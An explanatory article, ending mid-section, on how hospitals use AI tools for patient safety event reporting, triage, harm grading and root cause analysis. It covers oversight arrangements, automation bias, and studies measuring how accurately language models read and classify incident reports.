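# Human review of AI outputs in patient safety and quality governance: when it is mandatory and who may do it

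## Patient safety work and where AI enters it

Patient safety is the branch of health care concerned with harm caused by care itself rather than by the illness, such as a wrong dose, a fall, an operation on the wrong side or a diagnosis made too late. Hospitals work on it mainly by studying what went wrong. Staff report patient safety events, or incidents, which are events or omissions in care that harmed a patient or could have. Specialists sort the reports, teams investigate some of them, and managers then change equipment, staffing or procedures. Quality governance is the oversight of this work by executives and the board, who check that it happens and makes a difference.

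There are far more patient safety reports than people to read them. England's national recording service receives roughly 3 million records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Pennsylvania, which unusually also collects reports of events that did no harm, received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. About 4% of its reports concern serious events, according to the research director of the state's Patient Safety Authority in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. The IHI Lucian Leape Institute's *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by an expert panel at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, estimates that safety and quality staff often spend more than half their time just gathering data.

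Hospitals have begun to give parts of patient safety work to AI. Rasheed reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI-powered Patient Safety System now links all hospitals* (2026) that an AI-powered safety system now connects every hospital in the emirate and has more than 60,000 users. An AI output is anything such a tool produces in safety work, whether a flag, a category, a harm grade, a summary or a draft cause.

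Roles in patient safety work are fairly stable, though job titles vary and one person in a small hospital may fill several roles. Frontline clinicians are the nurses, doctors and pharmacists who treat patients, and they usually write the first report. The quality manager tracks the quality of care and runs projects to improve it. The patient safety officer runs event reporting and investigation. The risk manager manages the organisation's exposure to claims and often handles its dealings with insurers and outside bodies. The board quality committee oversees all of this work for the governing board and can demand answers from executives.

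### From the ward to the investigation list

In a hypothetical case, a nurse on a surgical ward's night shift sets an infusion pump to deliver ten times the morphine the surgeon ordered. The patient nearly stops breathing. A colleague notices, and the patient spends two days in intensive care and recovers.

A hospital usually learns of a patient safety event because somebody fills in a form. First reports tend to come from the staff directly involved, which is why *Reporting Patient Safety Events*, a primer on the US government's patient safety site, AHRQ PSNet, classes voluntary reporting as passive surveillance. Such reporting depends on people noticing an event and choosing to report it. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that more than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical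 records never reach the official reports.

AI now enters at this point in two ways. First, it helps process the report form. In *Finding safety risks sooner*, Personett describes the kind of tool his company, Press Ganey, sells. The reporter writes what happened in ordinary words, and the software suggests a category and possible contributing factors (conditions that made the event more likely or worse) and routes the report to a reviewer. Second, AI detects problems in the records without anyone filing a report. Personett contrasts manual audits of fewer than 10% of relevant charts with software that screens every one. Similar software reads patients' comments for safety concerns.

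Trujillo and colleagues built a detector of this sort and tested it on 300 ambulance charts of children in cardiac arrest, looking for errors with the drug epinephrine. A large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text that can read and write prose) extracts facts such as the child's weight, the dose and the times. Ordinary program code, which clinicians had checked, then applies rules to those facts. For example, it classes a dose of ten times the recommended amount or more as a severe overdose. A comparable tool for morphine could find the event on the surgical ward even if nobody reported it. If the tool misses the event and nobody reports it, there is nothing to triage, so every later step fails. A false alarm does less damage but takes up a reviewer's time, and AHRQ PSNet warns that a high proportion of the cases flagged by automated surveillance are false positives.

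The next step is triage, an initial sorting of reports by severity and urgency. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), US guidance endorsed by the Joint Commission (the main US accreditor of hospitals) and many others, describes how to do it. One person scores each event within 72 hours, using a matrix that combines the severity of the consequence with the likelihood of such an event. That person scores a near miss by its plausible outcome, because near misses occur 10 to 300 times more often than the harmful events they precede and offer a chance to learn without a patient being harmed.

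At one large Canadian health system, patient safety specialists screen incoming reports and pass the worrying ones to a committee of clinicians, safety specialists and managers, which decides their severity. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 101,239 reports from this system. Only 2,675 had gone to the committee, which judged 1,037 of them to be high-severity. The researchers trained models to rank reports by likely severity, and the best ranking was far better than one based on the reporters' own ratings. In their design, specialists would start at the top of the ranking and the committee would still decide severity.

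If the tool wrongly ranks a report near the bottom, reviewers may never read it, and the mistake will then go undetected. Chen and colleagues faced this problem in their own data, where they had to count the 98,564 reports that never reached the committee as not high-severity. They acknowledge that this assumption reflects the hospital's past triage decisions and does not show that those events raised no safety concern.

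Harm grading is closely tied to triage, and many systems do both at once. NHS England acknowledges that grading can be difficult for the people who record events, yet hospitals and national bodies can use the grade to pick incidents for review. Press Ganey describes AI that now suggests a severity grade to the frontline reporter. The Joint Commission defines a sentinel event as a patient safety event that reaches a patient and causes death, severe harm or permanent harm. The home care edition of its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) counts severe harm regardless of how long it lasts, so the morphine patient's case is still a sentinel event despite the full recovery. But a reporter, or a model reading a narrative that ends with a stable patient, could easily grade it as minor. The hospital might then not start the response that accreditation calls for, which includes telling its leaders and investigating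 at once.

Then someone decides whether to investigate. The usual method is a root cause analysis (RCA), a structured investigation of why an event happened and what in the system should change. It takes a team several weeks, so most events do not get one. AHRQ PSNet summarises a study of 104 cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. A standardised scoring tool recommended nearly 57% of the cases for analysis. The existing selection process would have selected 17%, and it missed 45 events with the potential for frequent, serious harm. Those omissions occurred without AI, but an AI severity score used in the same decision can produce the same kind of omission.

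For events that do not get their own investigation, the National Patient Safety Foundation recommends pooling similar ones, such as falls or medication errors, and reviewing them for common causes every quarter or half-year. AI tools can support this review by grouping reports into themes. At Stanford Medicine Children's Health, staff used to search 30-page weekly reports by hand. The hospital now uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list the problems in each report and sort them into broad and narrow categories, which feed dashboards. The Children's Hospital Association's *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI* (2025) reports that early versions mistook reporters' recommendations for facts, and that validation alone took about 85 hours. Pennsylvania's analysts use topic modelling, an older technique, to propose groupings across many reports, which they then refine by hand. A bad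 grouping can scatter related pump errors across several labels, so that the hospital spends its money on preventing falls while the pumps keep causing harm, even though no individual patient's case has been misjudged.

### From the evidence to the board

Suppose the hospital does investigate the morphine overdose, and staff have already taken the pump out of use. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends a team of four to six people who were not involved in the event but who interview those who were. The team visits the ward, examines the pump, reads the policies and the patient's record, speaks to the patient or family, and draws a timeline comparing what happened with what should have happened. AI can shorten the reading, and the IHI Lucian Leape Institute lists chart abstraction (pulling the relevant facts out of a medical record) and collating incident reports among the tasks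 it could make more efficient. But if an AI summary left out an earlier alarm from the same pump, the team would not know to ask about it.

The team uses this evidence to work out the contributing factors. For example, the ward may have had two models of pump with different decimal entry, and the nurse may have been covering for an absent colleague. The National Patient Safety Foundation wants supporting evidence for each factor and does not accept "human error" as a root cause, reasoning that if a well-trained person made the mistake, something in the system made it easy. The root-cause determination is the finding the organisation adopts on why the event happened, and corrective action and disclosure are based on it.

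Language models can also draft this analysis. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models the background and overview sections of 19 published radiotherapy incidents and asked for root causes, lessons and suggested actions. A wrong draft could lead to the wrong remedy. If the hospital accepts a draft that names only the nurse's keystroke as the cause, it will retrain the nurse and leave both types of pump on the ward.

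The corrective action plan lists the changes the organisation commits to, with owners, dates and measures. The National Patient Safety Foundation ranks actions higher the less they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. Buying one make and model of pump for the whole hospital is a stronger action, giving nurses a quiet room in which to program pumps is intermediate, and training or a second person's check is weaker. Preferably, the chief executive approves or rejects each action. AI tools may help find stronger options that worked elsewhere, but if they produce a plausible list of weak ones, the hospital may close the case believing that it has fixed the problem.

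As a final step, the National Patient Safety Foundation recommends presenting significant cases to the board and giving feedback to the patient or family, to staff and, where relevant, to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and studies such reports. The Joint Commission requires accredited organisations to analyse every sentinel event and encourages them to report it, but does not require them to do so. More than 30 US states use a list of serious reportable events from the National Quality Forum, a standards body, for their own required or voluntary reporting, according to 24x7 Magazine.

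Board members see AI output mostly as charts. Stanford's safety director hopes that Stanford's system will become "a single source of truth" for the committees that choose improvement projects. The more a committee relies on one source, the more a systematic error in it matters, because board members see totals and seldom the underlying reports. An error in a statement to an outside body is also awkward to retract.

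### Three ways to involve a person

Vendors and hospitals promise human oversight of these tools, but the phrase covers arrangements that protect patients to very different degrees. For example, an AI harm grade for the morphine event could be overseen in three ways. Under prior approval, usually called a human in the loop, the grade has no effect until a person has examined it and accepted, changed or rejected it. The reviewer of record is the named person who does this and answers for the decision. Under live monitoring, the grade takes effect at once and routes the report, while a safety officer watches the queue and can step in. A wrong grade stays in effect until the officer notices it. Under later audit, someone checks a sample of last quarter's grades. This can reveal that the tool regularly marks overdoses as minor, which can help future patients, but it comes too late to change how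 the hospital first handled this event. Hospitals can audit human scorers in the same way. The National Patient Safety Foundation suggests periodically reviewing recent scores to make sure they have not drifted from the agreed method.

One tool can combine these arrangements without anyone having planned it. When specialists read only the top 200 reports in an AI ranking, a person reviews each of those reports before anyone acts on it, but nobody reads the rest. Chart screening works the same way when staff look only at flagged records. A hospital can then truthfully say that a human reviews every alert, even though no human checks the reports or records the tool did not select.

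Even a person who checks an AI output may miss its errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it omits, when one's own check would have shown the error. For example, a safety officer who would have graded the morphine event as severe from the narrative alone may accept a "low harm" grade that is already filled in. The IHI Lucian Leape Institute says human oversight may be a "surprisingly weak protection" because people are poor at staying vigilant and their double checks of a mostly accurate tool can become perfunctory. U.S. Medicine reports a similar concern about AI-generated data in patient records, where studies have found errors getting through despite a policy that requires human proofreading.

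### What quality leaders expect

Chief quality officers from several countries, who belong to a network convened by IHI, have recently disagreed about how much AI will help with event reporting and review. Some expect AI to find patterns earlier, speed up learning and strengthen the analysis of themes across large numbers of events. Several others fear that it will oversimplify complex events and lose their context, especially where investigations are already thin and under-resourced. They also worry that biased algorithms could widen inequities between patient groups. Many in the network agree that the value of AI depends on a clear purpose, careful design and reliable data.

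Optimists and sceptics are partly talking about different steps in patient safety work. Optimists hope most for help with analysing thousands of reports, where no person could read everything and misfiling one or two would not alter the trend. Sceptics worry most about the single investigation, where the detail that explains the event may not be in any report. Stanford's experience partly supports both views, because its staff value the trend charts but had to teach the model to distinguish what happened from what a reporter recommended. Some organisations already use such tools, but IHI finds little real-world evidence of either the benefits or the risks, so neither side can settle the disagreement with results.

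IHI advises looking for weaknesses in existing event reviews before designing and testing AI for them. If a report on the morphine overdose reads only "pump set incorrectly, patient transferred", a language model can turn it into a fluent paragraph about pump safety, but it cannot recover the facts that there was a second model of pump and that a colleague was absent.

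## Why an AI output is not a root-cause determination

A root-cause determination is a decision that an organisation makes and must act on. A cause proposed by an AI tool may well be right, but it is only material for the investigation, because the tool has usually been given a small part of the evidence and the organisation must answer for whatever it adopts.

The same is true of a manager who reads an incident report at a desk and writes down a cause. AI makes this old problem harder to notice because a language model can turn four lines of text into a timeline, a set of causes and a list of actions that look like several weeks' work.

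### The tests of a thorough and credible analysis

The Joint Commission has published explicit tests for an analysis of this kind. Its specialists apply them to the analyses that organisations submit after sentinel events. Under the 2026 policy, a thorough analysis must:

- ask "why?" repeatedly until it reaches the system causes behind each step that led to the event
- examine systems and processes, and not just what individuals did
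- establish which factors, human or otherwise, bear most closely on the event, and which processes and systems lie behind it
- help to show where redesign might reduce risk
- look into every area that matters for this type of event
- identify points of risk and what they might contribute to such events
- find improvements that would make such events less likely, or conclude after analysis that there are none.

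The analysis must also be credible, and the Joint Commission sets out nine tests of credibility. The last column of the table applies each test to a draft that a language model wrote from the incident report alone.

| Test | Meaning | A draft from the report alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Readers can understand it | Usually passes |
| Accurate | Information and data are validated | Fails, since nobody has yet checked the report |
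| Precise | Objective, with no internal inconsistencies | Can pass, and a tool may spot contradictions |
| Relevant | Keeps to issues that relate, or may relate, to the event | Usually passes |
| Complete | Covers all causes and potential causes | Covers those in the report and those common in similar events |
| Systematic | Follows a method | Has the method's headings without its interviews and site visit |
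| Deep | Asks and answers every relevant "why", and explains any "not applicable" | Can ask, but often has no evidence for an answer |
| Broad | Covers all possible system factors, wherever they occur | Can list factors to check |
| Diverse in perspective | Includes a process owner or delegate, people close to the process and, when appropriate, a patient or relative | Fails, since it has one reporter's view |

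A process owner is the person responsible for how a piece of work runs, such as the head of the equipment service for infusion pumps. A capable model does well on the tests that concern writing and reasoning, but it fails those that require someone to check a fact or take part in the discussion, however well it writes.

The Joint Commission lets each organisation choose its own process, tools and methods, so an AI draft can still form part of the analysis. A senior leader does not have to join the daily work, but should help decide or approve the resulting actions.

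### How to state a cause

Investigators also have rules for wording a cause. The Joint Commission recommends, but does not require, a short set. The National Patient Safety Foundation gives a fuller version, the Five Rules of Causation, which the VA adapted from a report on aircraft maintenance errors. A causal statement consists of a cause, its effect, and the event that the effect made more likely. For example, noise in an emergency department distracted a doctor entering medication orders, which made a wrong dose more likely.

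Under the rules, a statement must show how the cause led to the effect, for example that an 80-hour working week led to fatigue and misread instructions, rather than only that "a resident was fatigued". It must use specific words, such as that a pump manual was in eight-point type with no illustrations, so nurses rarely opened it, rather than that "the manual is poorly written". It must also give a preceding cause for every human error and every breach of procedure. If a doctor picked the wrong dose from a screen, the statement should explain what about the screen made that easy. A failure to act counts as a cause only if somebody already had a duty to act.

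A language model can easily write causal statements in this form. The rules require a cause behind each error, and a model told to follow them will supply one whether or not anyone has looked for it. The National Patient Safety Foundation warns that applying the rules "is not a grammar exercise". A person has to check the stated cause against the evidence, for example by opening the pump manual and looking at the type.

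Wang and colleagues asked four language models to analyse published radiotherapy incidents and, while tuning their instructions, found that the wording affected how detailed the analysis was. A simple request for a root cause analysis produced descriptions of broad system failures. A request that followed professional guidelines, with a timeline, repeated "whys" and causal statements, produced much finer detail, including a specific gap in staff training. Both requests used the same incident narrative, so the extra detail came from closer reading or from inference, and an investigator would still have to find out whether the training gap existed.

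### From one account to a finding

An incident report is one person's early account. The reporter saw the event from one position, may have just dealt with an emergency, and is writing for readers who include the unit's managers. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* (2026) treats such reports as a partial and selective record, shaped by local culture and the design of the reporting system. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to find themes in 400 reports from a UK maternity service, then interviewed 14 of its clinicians. The interviews pointed to gaps in the reports, notably near misses and staff conduct. Complicated forms, a lack of feedback and doubts about whether it was safe to speak up had discouraged clinicians from reporting. The researchers concluded that AI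 can find patterns across many reports but "cannot overcome the epistemic limits of the data itself".

Causes often go unrecorded. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, worked with a nursing unit in a Los Angeles hospital on a problem the unit had chosen, interruptions at its drug-dispensing machine. Four incident reports and ten interviews yielded 21 contributing factors. Seventeen came only from interviews with nurses, three from both sources and one only from a report. The machine stood in the open by the nurses' station, and interruptions were so common that they seemed a routine part of care and hardly worth reporting.

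That comparison somewhat favours interviews, since the interviewers asked directly about causes and only four reports concerned the problem. But the unit's other reports also focused on individuals. In 48 medication reports from the previous six months, the researchers counted 33 unsafe acts by individuals, mostly slips, and no organisational or supervisory factors. They then trained the nurses to describe working conditions, but the next 41 reports still contained 27 unsafe acts and only two supervisory factors. Even an AI tool that read these reports perfectly would identify nurses' mistakes as the unit's main problem.

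A causal claim also needs a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Calling a confusing pump screen a cause means claiming that the overdose would have been less likely with a better screen. The report describes only what did happen, so investigators have to look elsewhere for the comparison, for instance on a ward with different pumps or on a night when the same mistake did no harm. Comparing a timeline of events with what should have happened reveals departures from procedure, but a departure may have made no difference, and patients can be harmed even when everyone has followed the procedure. The rule about a duty to act keeps investigators from listing a colleague's absence as a cause merely because the accident would have turned out differently if the colleague had happened to walk in, which is true of almost any accident.

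A language model draws on what it has learned about similar events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models' good results may partly reflect summarising and matching familiar patterns. Knowing what usually causes pump errors helps an investigator decide what to ask, but it cannot establish which of those causes was present in a particular incident.

Finally, a root-cause finding commits the organisation to act. The Joint Commission expects the corrective action plan to state, by job title, who will carry out each action, and expects the organisation to disclose the event to the patient and family. A wrong finding can waste money, leave the hazard in place and damage a nurse's reputation. Somebody must therefore be able to explain the finding, defend it and withdraw it if new evidence appears. In the National Patient Safety Foundation's scheme, the investigation team does this, and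 managers and families may comment on its findings but cannot overrule them. An AI tool holds no post and cannot authorise spending, and a hospital cannot meet its duty to a family by passing on the tool's explanation.

### The morphine overdose, investigated

Suppose the report on the hypothetical surgical ward overdose reads: "Morphine ordered at 2 mL/hour. Pump found running at 20. Rate corrected, patient moved to intensive care." An AI tool drafts the cause as "nurse misprogrammed pump", adds fatigue and distraction as possible factors, and proposes retraining and a check by a second person. The draft doesn't misread the report, and its main conclusion is the obvious one to draw from it. But it breaks the rule that a human error needs a preceding cause, and the report doesn't contain the information needed to identify one.

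The investigation team starts with the pump, which staff have set aside. Its log records each key press and shows that the nurse pressed 2, then 0, then start. This rules out "key bounce", a fault in which a single press registers twice. The manufacturer Cardinal Health warned of this fault in one family of pumps, in a notice reproduced in *Human Error?*, and gave the example of an intended 4.8 mL/hour becoming 44.8. A bounce on this ward would have produced 22, not 20. If the log had shown 22 after a single press, the team would have written to the manufacturer.

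Next, the team interviews the nurse. The National Patient Safety Foundation's central question, borrowed from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, is why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The nurse explains that on the ward's usual pumps the last digit is always a decimal, so pressing 2 and then 0 enters 2.0. This pump looked much the same but needed a separate press of the decimal key. Two colleagues, interviewed separately, say they made the same entry that month and corrected it, but neither filed a report.

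An equipment technician explains that the hospital had borrowed six pumps while its own were under repair. Nobody had loaded the hospital's dose limits onto them, so no warning appeared at 20 mL/hour. The technician then presses the same keys on both models. The usual pump runs at 2.0 mL/hour and the borrowed one at 20, a comparison that was needed to support the causal claim.

The team also considers the staff shortage, since the nurse was covering for an absent colleague. But the two nurses who made the same entry were working ordinary shifts, so the error also occurred without a shortage. The shortage may have made the error harder to catch, so the team records it as a possible contributing factor with weaker support.

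The team's main causal statement could now read: "The ward had two similar pumps that handle decimals differently, which led nurses to enter rates ten times too high on the borrowed model and increased the likelihood of an overdose." Another would cover the missing dose limits. The hospital withdraws the borrowed pumps and stops any pump from entering service without dose limits, instead of retraining one nurse. Its explanation to the family also changes, and it accepts responsibility for putting those pumps on the ward.

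The AI draft correctly said that the nurse pressed the wrong keys for that pump. It answered only the first "why", which was as far as the available evidence went. A better draft might have helped the team by listing a mix of pump models among ten possible causes, but the team would still have needed the log, the interviews and the technician's test to pick it out.

### Which limits better models remove

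Misreading and invention are faults of the model and should become less common as models improve. In Wang and colleagues' test of four models, all since replaced by newer ones, 11% to 61% of each model's analyses contained fabricated or inaccurate details. In one case, which shows what improvement would look like, the incident turned out to be a routine alert during treatment, with no harm and no failure in the work, but three models still produced causes for it. The fourth produced no analysis and so failed all of the study's measures, although the expert reviewers agreed with its reading of the case.

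Missing evidence is a different kind of limit. Even a model that reads well cannot identify the borrowed pumps from a report that does not mention them, though a better model can recognise more reliably that something is missing. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Singapore General Hospital that marks such gaps. A nursing supervisor who has looked into an incident tells the tool what happened and why. The tool drafts a structured report and leaves a visible marker wherever an important element is absent. The supervisor must fill each gap and check the whole draft before filing it. The hospital treats the output as help with documentation, not as the investigation's conclusion.

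Reports by supervisors who chose to use the tool were more complete than earlier reports. But Teo and colleagues could not assess their accuracy, because the system kept no recording to compare the text with. A report can have an entry under every heading, including causes, and still be wrong about why the patient fell.

Participation and accountability are needed however good the model is. A process owner who helps work out that borrowed pumps bypass the usual checks also learns what has to change, and can object if the proposed remedy would fail in practice. IHI warns that an AI analysis may be less robust than deliberation among the people involved, because they understand the system and its conditions better than AI tools can "at this stage". That gap may narrow, but even if a tool understood the ward perfectly, the hospital would still have to decide whether to adopt the finding and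 be accountable for it.

### AI agents that gather their own evidence

The argument from missing evidence weakens if the tool can retrieve the evidence itself. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves patients' records by itself, gathers the supporting evidence and labels outcomes such as a cancer's return, in about 10 to 30 seconds per patient. Where its labels disagreed with the hospital's registry, the registry was more often wrong.

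With access to the right systems, a similar agent could have pulled the pump's log, the staff rota, the repair records and the loan agreement before the investigation team first met. It could also have searched years of reports for other tenfold errors. It might well have proposed the mix of pumps as the leading explanation, with supporting evidence. A hospital that gives its tools only the report form should not blame AI for the limits this creates.

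Some evidence would remain out of an AI agent's reach. The two colleagues' near misses were in no database, and somebody had to put both pumps on a bench and press the keys. An agent could question every nurse on the ward, including the night staff whom investigators find hard to meet, and follow up on their answers, but nurses might not answer frankly. Seferian and colleagues suspect that their interviews yielded so much because nurses felt safer talking face to face, unrecorded, with neutral outsiders than writing something their supervisors would read. The National Patient Safety Foundation also prefers interviews in person, without supervisors present, and has interviewers explain that what they hear is confidential. A conversation with an agent would normally leave a transcript. Some staff may still find a machine easier to talk to than a manager, so hospitals would need to test whether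 staff speak frankly to an agent before relying on one for interviews.

Ding and colleagues go further and expect systems of cooperating agents to triage incidents, notify the people responsible and carry out root cause analyses autonomously. Wang and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that review, also foresee agents that watch for events and produce "initial root cause analyses". But they call human-led analysis irreplaceable because a genuine root cause analysis requires people to investigate the workflow, review system logs and deliberate across professions. An agent can already do part of the log review, so that reason for keeping people in charge is weaker than it sounds.

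Neither group has tested an agent that runs an investigation, though an autonomous one could examine every event, where hospitals now investigate a few, and apply the same method at any hour. Ding and colleagues cite Wang's study as matching human experts with over 90% accuracy. That figure appears to refer to the 92% of the best model's proposed causes that medical physicists judged correct. Only about 70% of that model's proposals matched a cause in the published expert report. The physicists judged the rest from professional knowledge, which can establish that a cause is plausible but not that it operated in that clinic.

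The agent's success with patient records also does not show that it can determine root causes. An expert can check its answer about whether a cancer came back because that is usually documented, but the cause of an overdose is often not documented until an investigation has established it. An agent that can show its evidence, including evidence against its own conclusion, would give the team far more than a draft written from the report. The hospital would still need people to check that evidence, hear from those involved and adopt the finding.

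### How good are human analyses?

A defender of AI can reply that human investigators often fail the same tests. The National Patient Safety Foundation concedes that root cause analysis has had "inconsistent success", and that the same events recur in organisations that have already analysed them. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the English health service. In one, 27 of 29 mental health organisations named root cause analysis as their main method for serious incidents, and their investigators' training fell below the recommended standard. In another, 60% of staff who had filed incident reports had seen similar incidents happen again. The review also found that investigators may overlook what patients and families contribute.

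Good fact-finding does not guarantee a strong remedy. Seferian and colleagues' interviews produced 20 of the 21 factors, but the researchers left the choice of action to the unit's nursing directors. The directors put a "quiet zone" sign on the dispensing machine and introduced a policy of deferring non-urgent calls during the morning medication round. Both measures depend on people noticing and complying, which makes them weaker actions. In a study of 133 radiation incidents in CT scanning, reviewed by Louch and colleagues, the usual recommendation was support and further training for staff.

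Some evidence supports root cause analysis. AHRQ PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* cites a 2013 study in which VA facilities that performed more analyses had lower rates of adverse events than those that performed fewer than four. Well-run facilities may both do more analyses and harm fewer patients, so the link does not prove that the analyses prevented harm.

This record is a good argument for using AI to help investigators. A tool can point to a factor nobody has examined, flag a cause that lacks evidence, or find a stronger action that another hospital has tried. Many events would otherwise get no analysis, and for these an AI draft may be a clear gain if staff treat it as a hypothesis. A hospital whose own analyses are perfunctory has little reason to assume they are more accurate than a good AI draft.

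Poor human analyses are a weaker argument for letting AI make the finding. Investigators fall short largely because they lack training and time, staff fear blame, and managers choose cheap remedies. A faster draft changes little of that, and a model trained on published analyses may well recommend more retraining. The sensible response is to hold human analyses to the Joint Commission's tests too, and to send back those that fail.

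### England's objection to the single cause

NHS England has a more basic objection, which is that investigators should not look for a root cause at all. Its *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2025) argues that root cause analysis was meant to examine whole systems but in practice prompts simple, linear reasoning from cause to effect, and has "consistently failed to deliver benefits" on the scale needed. Under the national Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which the guide supports, organisations should explore many contributory factors and how they interact.

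On this view, safety arises from the interaction of people, tasks, tools, surroundings and the wider organisation, so examining any one alone is not enough. Investigators should also study "everyday work", meaning how staff routinely adjust what they do as conditions change. NHS England endorses the SEIPS (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) framework to ensure investigators cover all of these elements.

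The morphine case supports much of this. If the ward had used only one type of pump, or if someone had loaded the dose limits, the patient would probably not have been harmed. Neither condition is more of a root cause than the other. A study of everyday work would also have found, perhaps before anyone was hurt, that nurses were quietly correcting the same wrong entry as a habit.

The objection is to the word "root" and to the habit of stopping at one cause. American guidance has moved some way towards this view. The National Patient Safety Foundation calls the term "root cause analysis" problematic because it implies that there is only one cause, and the Joint Commission asks for all causes and potential causes. A root-cause determination can therefore name several interacting factors. An English hospital that avoids the term still has to decide which explanation to act on and give to the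 family.

In the English approach, a language model is well suited to proposing factors under each heading of a framework like SEIPS, which may stop a team from settling on the first plausible cause. But the approach also examines interactions and daily workarounds, which are among the details incident reports are least likely to contain, so a draft written from the report is even further from a finding.

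NHS England also advises organisations not to repeat an investigation when they already understand a type of incident well, and to put the effort into improvement instead. The guide's example of a well-understood problem is one that organisations have already investigated thoroughly, with an improvement plan under way to address its contributory factors. An AI summary of 300 reports of "pump set incorrectly" is not proof of such understanding, however well the tool has grouped them.

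## How accurately AI reads and analyses incident reports

Language models are now good at finding what an incident report states. They are less accurate at sorting reports into fine categories and judging severity, and their accuracy at identifying causes is the hardest to establish. Within a study, scores usually fall as the task requires more judgement. Comparing scores between studies is less reliable because researchers used different reports, models and measures.

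### What the scores measure

Suppose a hospital has 100 reports, five of which describe severe harm. An AI tool flags eight as severe and is right about four.

| Measure | Question it answers | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all the reports did the tool classify correctly? | 95% |
| Precision | What share of the flagged reports were really severe? | 50% |
| Recall | What share of the severe reports did the tool flag? | 80% |

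If 5% of incident reports describe severe events, a tool that flags nothing is 95% accurate but misses every severe event. Precision and recall therefore matter more than accuracy for rare events.

Every score also depends on an answer key. If the key is the text of the report, a high score means the tool reproduced the text faithfully, even if the reporter was mistaken. If the key is a set of labels people gave the same reports, the score measures agreement with those people. For causes, the key is usually a written analysis by experts. A model can score well while repeating the experts' mistakes, and it can lose marks for naming a real cause they left out.

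Human answer keys contain errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of generative AI in hospital administration, cites a test in which a model extracted data for hospital quality reports. The model agreed with manual reviewers 90% of the time, and reviewer errors caused four of the ten disagreements. The review also warns against taking a good score as evidence that patients benefit. In one randomised trial, AI-assisted record review with feedback raised compliance with a set of sepsis treatment steps from 70.1% to 82.9%, but the researchers detected no change in intensive care admissions or deaths.

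### Finding what a report states

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports* (Denecke and Paula, 2025) is the most detailed test of extraction. The researchers ran Gemma-2 on 10,063 reports from Switzerland's national incident database. They chose this small Google model, which runs on a laptop, because the reports are sensitive and many quality departments have no better hardware. For each report, the model had to name the event, its cause and the contributing factors, using only the text. One researcher then checked 100 results by hand.

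| Output | Correct | Incomplete | Incorrect | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 90% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| Cause | 84% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Contributing factors | 72% | 2% | 17% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher figure for events, 92%. Accuracy was lower for contributing factors, mainly because the model interpreted the reports or invented information. One reporter wrote only that a patient had received oxycodone 10/5 mg instead of Oxynorm 10 mg, and noted "monitoring of the patient", apparently as the response. The model listed the lack of a double-check system and inadequate patient monitoring as contributing factors. The reporter mentioned neither, though both are common in medication errors.

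Such additions can distort totals as well as single cases. A lack of double-checking recurred in the model's output across the full set of reports. Many reporters may well have described that problem, but in the oxycodone case the model added it to a report that did not mention it. A manager who saw only the count could not tell how many mentions came from the Swiss hospitals' reports and how many the model had added.

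The model made a different error in complex cases. A patient with reduced kidney function received a painkiller that can damage the kidneys and then developed kidney failure. The model recorded the kidney failure as the event and missed the decision to give the drug, which is the part a hospital could change.

In the pilot at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, patient safety officers confirmed 93% of the issues that GPT-4o listed. According to the Children's Hospital Association, the AI lists contained two or three times as many issues as the manual lists. The 93% is a form of precision, so it doesn't show how many issues the model missed. The larger number of issues suggests that it missed fewer than the staff had. However, the officers were judging a list they had been given, which makes approval easier than an independent reading would. The team had also steered the model towards root-cause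 statements already in the reports, so a cause on its list is normally the reporter's own opinion.

These results support using a model to draft a list of the problems a report describes if readers can easily check the list against the original, as they can in Stanford's dashboards by clicking through to the report text. The Swiss figures do not support using a model to count contributing factors without a check, at least with a model that small.

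### Sorting reports into categories

*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026), a study in the Swedish region of Västmanland, tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini could recognise medication errors. Two hospital pharmacists independently classified 200 reports to provide the reference standard. The model's classifications matched theirs on 192 reports (96%). Agreement on the stage at which the error arose, such as prescribing, dispensing or administration, was lower, at 76.5%.

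Some of the eight disagreements were clear misreadings. The model mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug, and in another case it did not count the disinfectant chlorhexidine as a medicine. In two others, it applied its written rules strictly, while the pharmacists considered communication or organisation more broadly. At least one other case, a technical fault that later created a medication risk, could reasonably have been classified either way.

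The researchers first gave the model examples of how staff had classified the region's past reports, and it matched the manual labels only about half the time. More than 500 people had classified those reports, and they had done so inconsistently. Agreement improved when the researchers wrote down the unwritten rules that experienced pharmacists used. The final score therefore measures how well the model reproduced the judgement of this region's pharmacists, and another hospital would have to supply its own rules.

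Accuracy also depends on the mix of reports. Medication errors make up only 5–6% of the region's incidents, so a program that never identified one would be about 94% accurate across all reports. A hospital planning to screen every report for medication errors would need to know the tool's precision and recall on that full set.

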